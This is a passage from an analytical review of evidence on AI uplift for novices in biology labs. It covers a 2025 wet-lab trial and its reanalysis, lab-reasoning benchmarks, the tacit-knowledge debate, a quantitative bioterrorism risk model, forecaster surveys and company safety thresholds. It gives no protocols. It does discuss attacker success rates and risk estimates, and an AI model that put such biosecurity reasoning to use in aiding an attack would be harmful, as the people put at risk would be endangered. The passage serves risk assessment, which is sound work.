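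None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with the AI group 14 percentage points ahead. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant: 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. But the researchers ran several such tests without correcting for how many they ran, so one positive result is only modest evidence. They also tested only whether AI helped, so the trial was not designed to show whether AI made people perform worse.

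Even a participant who completed all three core tasks would not have carried out the whole process from start to finish. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so a mistake in one did not affect the next.

With so few successes, one or two people can change the result. If two more AI users had finished the core tasks, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The 95% interval is so wide that the chatbot could have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

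The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the control group's actual success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling to 12.3% (an odds ratio of 2), and it would have missed even a rise to 17.4% (an odds ratio of 3) about one time in four.

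The results also show that multiplying average success rates can be misleading. The control group's rates on the three core tasks multiply to 1.2%, or about one person, but five people completed all three. The AI group's rates multiply to 2.0%, or one or two people, but four completed all three. This is partly because nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with cells, and because the researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failing. But some people were probably also better at laboratory work in general, like the capable half of the mixed group of attackers discussed earlier.

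### The pooled estimate

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical and that some participants are more able than others. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

The ratio of 1.42 is for a single task, not for a novice's chance of completing the whole sequence. If three independent tasks each had a ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be 2.9. But the model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the control group's 6.6%, that would mean a success rate of 8.7% with AI, with an interval from 4.5% to 15.5%.

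Fewer AI users than controls completed the core sequence, but the statistical model still estimates the ratio for that sequence to be above 1 because it also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. Pooling the tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps with different tasks in similar ways, and less so if it helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative. The pooled estimate is still the best single summary of the trial, and it makes a very large average effect unlikely.

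### Getting further without finishing

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of the DNA task.

The steps were far from independent, because the same people took all of them and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. An analysis that allowed for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Treating the steps as separate coin tosses would overstate the evidence, because it implies that a result at least this lopsided in AI's favour would happen by chance only about once in 180,000 trials.

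AI seems to have helped most with getting started. In the DNA task, 22 AI users and 18 controls produced at least one roughly correct result, but only 12 AI users went on to complete the task, compared with 14 controls. That reversal could easily be due to chance, but it still shows why partial progress is a poor measure of whether help is good enough for people to finish the whole task.

AI users were also faster at some things. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and the typical successful AI user needed three attempts, compared with four for controls. In the warm-up, the typical numbers were five and eight. Participants had unlimited attempts, which probably hid some of this advantage, since a control who needed one more attempt could make it. For someone with money or time for only three attempts, needing a fourth could mean failure.

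### Evidence of unreliable help

The models' usefulness varied with the task. The models gave participants workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. The DNA task required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

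People who used AI more did not clearly do better either. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text, usually a word or part of one). The researchers could test the link between use and success only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with either a useful effect or none. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells in the two groups combined, but the link was not statistically significant within the AI group alone.

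About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although judging cell health is partly a visual skill. Some of them may have missed available help, but those who uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the AI group's loss of confidence to the models' limitations and not to the difficulty of the work.

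This looks like the learning Jones and colleagues saw when they told students which of a chatbot's answers were wrong. Feedback came more slowly in the laboratory, but eight weeks of it was apparently enough to lower people's trust. It is not known whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice or only ignored more advice of every kind.

### A second look at the DNA task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, which was to choose which pieces to join and by what method. They expected language models to be especially useful here because the choice needed no manual skill.

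According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 AI users requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed because of poor hands-on laboratory skills.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

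| AI users in the DNA task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choice | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | Not assessed | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked at any level of laboratory skill, and the other 17 failed despite having a workable plan.

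For those 31, the wrong choice was a critical error. They were still making it in their last attempt, although in principle they could have recovered by starting again as often as they liked and getting their products checked within a day. The mistake took minutes to make on a computer but became visible only after a round of laboratory work, and even then the novice had to work out that the plan was at fault.

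This was also the task on which the trial's researchers had expected AI to make the largest difference. When planning the trial, they assumed that 58.5% of people would succeed at it without AI and 85.5% with it. In fact, 18% succeeded without AI and 16% with it.

### How much did wrong advice explain?

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, and that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier. The notebooks support the conclusion about manual skill well, but the effect of model mistakes is harder to establish.

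A wrong choice recorded in a notebook did not necessarily come from a chatbot. Some participants may have left out information that the model needed, ignored a correct answer, or not asked. The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice, but that advice probably caused only some of the 31 bad plans.

The other 31 would not necessarily have succeeded 41% of the time with a good plan. The 29 who ended up with one may have been more careful or more able, which would also have helped them in the lab. If the others had succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%. If they had succeeded at half that rate, it would have risen to 24%. But some of the 29 may have found the right plan late and had little time left to practise, in which case better advice from the beginning could have raised their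 own success rate above 41%.

A more serious gap is that the published reanalysis recodes only the AI users, so it doesn't show how many people without AI also had unworkable plans. The original finding that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates doesn't settle this, because it relied on the coding that proved too generous.

Fourteen controls completed the DNA task. If 41% of controls with a workable plan succeeded, then about 34 controls had one, compared with 29 people in the AI group. In that case, AI made planning slightly worse. But if only 20 controls had a workable plan, AI improved planning, and the controls with a plan did much better at the lab work than the AI users did, with 70% of them succeeding. The recoded figures for the AI group are consistent with both possibilities. They are more useful for explaining why so few AI users succeeded than for explaining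 why AI users did no better than controls.

In the same reanalysis, the 2026 models no longer made these mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. A novice using one should therefore be less likely to take an unworkable plan into the laboratory, so Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find greater uplift.

Even if this correction had led every AI user to complete the DNA task, no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, because only 14 of the 77 produced the harmless virus. That share would still be nearly three times the control group's 6.6%. The limit could have been higher, because better advice on DNA might also have left people more time for the virus task.

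### Smaller trials

There is little other evidence from hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes earlier studies of this kind as rare, and as small (at most ten participants), short, or both. One is *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

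A study of ten people gives very little information about the size of AI's effect. Suppose four of the five people with AI succeed, but only one of the five without it does. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still arise by chance about 10% of the time.

Pilots are useful mainly for finding out whether a task is too easy, too hard or badly explained before a larger trial. They don't always reveal these problems. Active Site's researchers tested their tasks in advance and consulted experts, but still greatly underestimated how difficult novices would find the tasks.

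### Can newer models read laboratory results?

When a novice returns to a chatbot after a failure, the chatbot needs to work out what went wrong from a description, a photograph or a set of measurements, suggest what to do next, and give correct instructions for doing it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests the first part of this with 100 routine tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which older tests may miss because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

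Deciding what to do next seems to be harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. (LabBench is not the LAB-Bench question set mentioned earlier.) Each agent saw the records that existed when the laboratory had to decide, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to commit to a next step. The researchers marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

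| Agent | Average share of criteria met | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34% to 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33% to 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23% to 37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23% to 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13% to 24% |

The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Adding a one-sentence hint revealed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, by mentioning the observation that seems odd, but a novice would not know which observation to mention. The same model could therefore give good advice to the scientist but poor advice to the novice.

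These scores probably understate how useful the models are to a beginner. An agent would lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that differed from the laboratory's actual decision, and decisions in drug discovery are harder than most of the problems a beginner meets. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how consistent its advice is.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

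The trial renewed an old argument about whether a lack of laboratory experience protects the public. Some readers took its result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough yet.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the case that hands-on skill is a barrier to making biological weapons. AI makes a significant difference if the hard part is finding information, but contributes less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice. The article's first example is the most basic thing biologists do, moving liquid from one container to another. Almost every step of biological work, it notes, involves liquid.

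Jia and colleagues think this kind of skill is a weak defence. They note that researchers have used "tacit knowledge" to mean three different things. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that is hard to find in practice. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory. "Communal" knowledge exists only in the coordinated work of a group. In the Soviet sapphire measurements, knowing the right type of grease was weak tacit knowledge, while the skill that took a year of practice was largely somatic.

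Jia and colleagues argue that very many people acquire muscle memory for laboratory work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, some still in secondary school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

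Students are an imperfect comparison because they have teachers, classmates and suppliers who are happy to help them. Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that adapting a procedure to different equipment or local conditions takes months or years to learn. A person working in secret would have to learn this without a supervisor, and no written protocol can anticipate every difference between the laboratory where it was written and the one where it is used.

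The trial removed the teachers and classmates, and its results partly support each side. Without AI or an instructor, 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a task that supposedly relies on tacit knowledge such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The trial's researchers say this rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning calculations had assumed 53%. They also say it challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor. Many participants evidently learned by watching videos. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because a demonstration conveys manual skill better than text does.

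Fewer than one person in five in either group succeeded at each of the DNA, virus and RNA tasks. These results look more like evidence for the barrier, but they alone don't prove that hands-on skill was the obstacle. At least 31 of the AI users who failed the DNA task had a bad plan. People had less time for the RNA task because the researchers released it only in the 23rd session, and nobody could start the virus task until their cells had survived.

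Brent and McKelvey challenge the barrier with a case from outside the laboratory trials, in which a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive without a chatbot's advice. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without an expert present. But it is a single success, and it involved chemistry, where Danzig thought a trained person could follow a recipe more easily than in biology. People who tried something similar and failed would be much less likely to become a case study.

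Such cases also complicate the argument that AI increases the risk. If a person can already learn the manual skills from videos and practice, the danger is greater than many people assume, but AI is not the cause. Any uplift from AI would then have to come from help with other tasks, such as choosing a workable plan or diagnosing a failure. Accuracy matters a great deal in those tasks, and the mid-2025 models often failed at them. Jia and colleagues leave for a later article the question of how AI changes the barriers.

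The trial's researchers are more cautious than either side. They warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a complete project, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. They also say their results do not estimate the worst that leading AI could do. The participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, most were new to using AI this way, and better tools have appeared since.

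The DNA task shows fairly clearly that neither bad planning nor bench work was the only obstacle. Of the 29 AI users with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial as models improve. If nearly all novices then choose the right plan and about a third complete the task, wrong advice will have been a large part of the problem in 2025. If they choose the right plan but the success rate stays below 20%, better advice will have fixed the planning while most novices still failed at a later step.

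## How much does imperfect help change the overall risk?

Laboratory trials measure how AI changes one person's chance of success. The overall risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that scammers make a million attempts a year and 0.1% of them succeed. If a chatbot raises this to 0.11%, there will be 100 more victims a year, although no trial of ordinary size could detect such a small gain. Now suppose that one person per century attempts a very difficult attack, and a much better chatbot raises their chance of success from 1% to 50%. That adds about one success every 200 years, but if each success killed a million people, the chatbot would add about 5,000 deaths a year on average.

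### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied this reasoning to people who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, alone or in groups of up to five. The model multiplies six quantities, which the table gives for three categories of people. Where there are two figures, the second is for a future in which AI helps.

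| Quantity | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
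| People per million who try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Chance that the virus then kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti defines the future scenario as one in which tests show that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months, and helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many possible years, most of which have no such epidemic.

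Multiplying the rounded central figures in the table gives 0.16% and 1.14%. These differ slightly from Righetti's totals because Righetti calculated those by simulation, drawing each quantity from a wide range. The published tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed. For people without doctorates, some tables give this share as 33% and others as 26%.

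The rounded figures are still good enough to show where the increase comes from.

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates do better in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also do better | 0.69% |
| More people without doctorates also try | 1.14% |

The 10-point gain a trial would measure almost triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase depends on assumptions about people outside the trial and about how many people would try. AI's help with planning adds nothing to the total, because Righetti assumes the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage roughly offsets it.

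Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median forecast was a rise from 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% a year (range 0.1% to 3.3%). The six experts alone expected a smaller proportional rise, from 0.2% to 0.6%. These forecasts are only weak confirmation of the model, because the reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first and may have stayed close to its numbers. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

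The ranges with and without AI also overlap, but the increase is less uncertain than the overlap suggests. Nobody knows how many people would try or whether their virus would spread, but a mistake about either would move both estimates in the same direction, so the ratio between them is less uncertain than the estimates themselves.

The model has no separate term for the reliability of AI. Wrong advice affects its results only by reducing the number of people who succeed, for example by making them give up. Righetti assumes that of the attackers who put in at least a month of work, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He uses a survey of experts and superforecasters, whose median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. As a result, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the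 expected successes, although very few persist that long.

An attacker can in principle recover from an error that wastes three months, but half of the people who have already worked for three months would quit within the next three. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to help people who give up within a few months, and they have the least time to discover its mistakes.

### Would more people try?

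The number of attempts is one of the hardest quantities to estimate. Righetti based the estimate for science graduates partly on about two comparable cases in 30 years. Public records can miss a lot. They show about eight incidents involving one poison in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

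The number of attempts and the skill of those making them also multiply each other's effect on risk. In Righetti's simulations, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both brings them above 100,000.

AI could encourage attempts by making success seem more likely, whether or not it is. Righetti assumes that attempts among people without doctorates would double, because people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish. Part of this argument has some experimental support. Shaw and Nave found that people became more confident after using a chatbot, even when it had misled them. But in the 2025 laboratory trial, AI users became less convinced over eight weeks that the models were helping. False confidence might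 therefore lead some people to start projects they later abandon.

No study shows that chatbots have increased the number of attempts. The nearest evidence comes from other subjects and is mixed. Righetti cites research suggesting that media coverage can inspire further suicides and mass shootings, but notes that the Covid-19 pandemic did not seem to increase ISIS and al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons.

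A chatbot that seems reliable might also draw people away from simpler methods. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to figures Righetti cites, while the four men who bombed London in 2005 killed 52 in one morning. Someone who abandoned a bomb plot to work on a biological weapon would therefore probably kill fewer people, and most likely none.

Expected deaths can still rise if AI leads attackers to switch from simple plots to a method that will probably fail. On Righetti's figures, a science graduate who tries to start an epidemic without AI has about a 0.05% chance of succeeding. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, each attempt carries about 1,300 expected deaths. Switching reduces expected harm only if the new method could not cause a catastrophe or its chance of success is practically zero. Righetti reports research finding that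 lone attackers usually choose simple plots, but there is no direct evidence that AI leads them to switch.

Finally, longer and more ambitious projects give attackers more time to expose themselves. In studies Righetti reviewed, 21% to 26% of lone attackers revealed details of their plans to someone, and one study found that 76% leaked information of some kind. But time alone does not guarantee an arrest. Another study found an average of 1,900 days between a lone attacker's first preparations and arrest.

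Of these three effects, exposure has the most direct evidence, because AI companies detect suspicious users and sometimes alert the authorities. But nobody has published a count of attackers whom the police caught because using a chatbot lengthened their project or left a record of it.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

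| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most of them overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virology experts made the largest errors, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard it is to begin. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

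The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter put it at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Most of them apparently did not think the risk depended heavily on what novices could do with the models of 2025.

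They thought a larger effect would raise the risk more. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift thus corresponded to roughly double the estimated risk.

This is a much smaller proportional rise than in Righetti's scenario, partly because the forecasters also counted accidents, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, and attacks by groups larger than five. If novices caused a third of the original 0.3% and became five times as dangerous while everything else stayed the same, the total would be 0.7%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how a large uplift for one group can have a modest effect on the total.

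Parry and colleagues asked about hypothetical results and also collected forecasts after the actual results came out. The median forecast was then that 7% of AI users would succeed in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since AI has improved faster on standard tests than most forecasters expected, and 2026 models no longer make some of the mistakes that held back novices in 2025.

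### Novices or trained people?

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that AI could help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats, and that it could help highly skilled people create biological weapons. Researchers disagree about which risk deserves more attention.

One argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti's model has more than 130 science graduates for every person with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Novices also have more room to improve. Someone with a 20% chance of success can become at most five times as likely to succeed, while someone with a 1% chance could become 100 times as likely. Righetti focused on lone attackers because better-equipped groups may already be able to do the work without AI.

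The argument for focusing on trained people is that they are more likely to attempt an attack, more likely to succeed and better at catching errors. On Righetti's figures, a person with the relevant doctorate is about 500 times as likely as a science graduate to attempt an attack and succeed in a given year. People with these doctorates therefore account for about 74% of the risk without AI, even though there are few of them. In the AI scenario, their share falls to 21% and science graduates' share rises to 60%.

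The balance shifts in large part because of errors. In the earlier example of a plan with four critical errors, a novice who corrects each one half the time ended up with a sound plan 6% of the time, and an expert who corrects 90% of them did so 66% of the time. With only one error, the figures would be 50% and 90%, making the novice eight times as likely to have a sound plan but the expert only 1.4 times as likely. Novices gain more than trained people when help becomes reliable because trained people can already use unreliable help.

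The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much novice uplift affected the total risk at that time. Its pooled analysis estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks. If that ratio applied to everyone without a doctorate in Righetti's model, and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by about 8%. Given the uncertainty in the trial's estimate, the change could plausibly be anywhere from an 8% fall to a 35% rise. By comparison, doubling the success rate of people with doctorates would raise that chance by 74%.

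That doubling is an assumption, because no large trial has measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with hands-on work. In a post for METR, one of the laboratory trial's researchers calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now. These will be harder to run than trials of novices, because experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. But relying only on trials of novices could give false reassurance, since trained people may benefit from a new model well before beginners do.

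There is some evidence that trained people are already a practical concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 for work that could support biological weapons were scientists, though Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Such cases don't show that novices are less dangerous, because a scientist's questions may be easier to recognise as serious.

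### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological attacks. The review found four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan. One reported that models could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND and OpenAI trials included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but gave too few details to judge the result.

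Their other main argument is that information is an early step in the chain from an idea to an attack. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to cause harm. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. A model could therefore give much better information without making a successful attack likely.

Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical about specialised AI tools that predict protein structures or design new proteins, which often performed worse in practice than in simulations, had little training data and needed skilled users. They asked researchers to study the whole chain of steps leading to harm instead of testing only models' knowledge. They also wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing the risk, and described biological harm from AI as a future risk,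 not an immediate threat.

Some of the evidence has changed since 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were more than three times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet. They also argue that tests using standalone questions probably underestimate how much a model can help over a long conversation. The early trials were weak evidence of safety even in 2024 because they were so small.

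The whole-chain argument has held up better. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI users got further on most steps but were no more likely to finish, as Peppin and colleagues would have predicted. But the argument is more useful for judging how high the risk is than how much AI changes it, because a low risk can still grow several times over.

Righetti's model is in effect the whole-chain analysis that the sceptics asked for, including the obstacles outside the laboratory. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so the earlier figure of 30,000 is near the low end. A sceptic could fairly object that most of the model's inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The results depend on those judgements being right, and the model does not replace the experiments that Peppin and colleagues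 found missing.

OpenAI accepts that the need for access to laboratories and materials still hinders attackers, but says these physical barriers are "not absolute".

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have to decide how much help is too much before these questions are settled. They publish frameworks that define the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

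OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic technical background to create known threats, according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach.

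"Counterfactual" means compared with what people could do otherwise. OpenAI fixed its baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If it instead compared each model only with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a large uplift without any single model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy used similar language. It set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, and it set the same threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8.

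Anthropic (2026) says that the rewrite introduced reports that quantify the risk from all its released models, and that a revision in May changed the threshold for entirely new chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic regards this as a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among the changes to the policy.

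None of these definitions states how often a model's help must be right. "Enables" suggests that the user has to succeed at the whole task, and a model that often made critical errors could hardly replace a leading specialist. But "meaningful" and "significantly" could describe a model that is excellent at most steps and wrong about one that matters, or a model that helps one user in 20. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same test results show that a model meets a definition.

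Righetti's thresholds avoid part of this problem because they are based on what people achieve. If the AI raises the share of graduates who finish the work by 10 percentage points, it was reliable enough for them, whatever mistakes it made. A company using such a threshold would not need a separate reliability standard for the people and conditions in the trial, but it would still have to consider whether real attackers have more time, better tools or more experience. According to the post for METR, outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

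It is also difficult to choose how large an increase should count as meaningful. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate from 1% to 2% would increase the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 19%, even if nothing else changed. Some people would call that increase in risk meaningful, but a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in success rate. That is roughly 30 times as many as took part in the largest laboratory trial so far.
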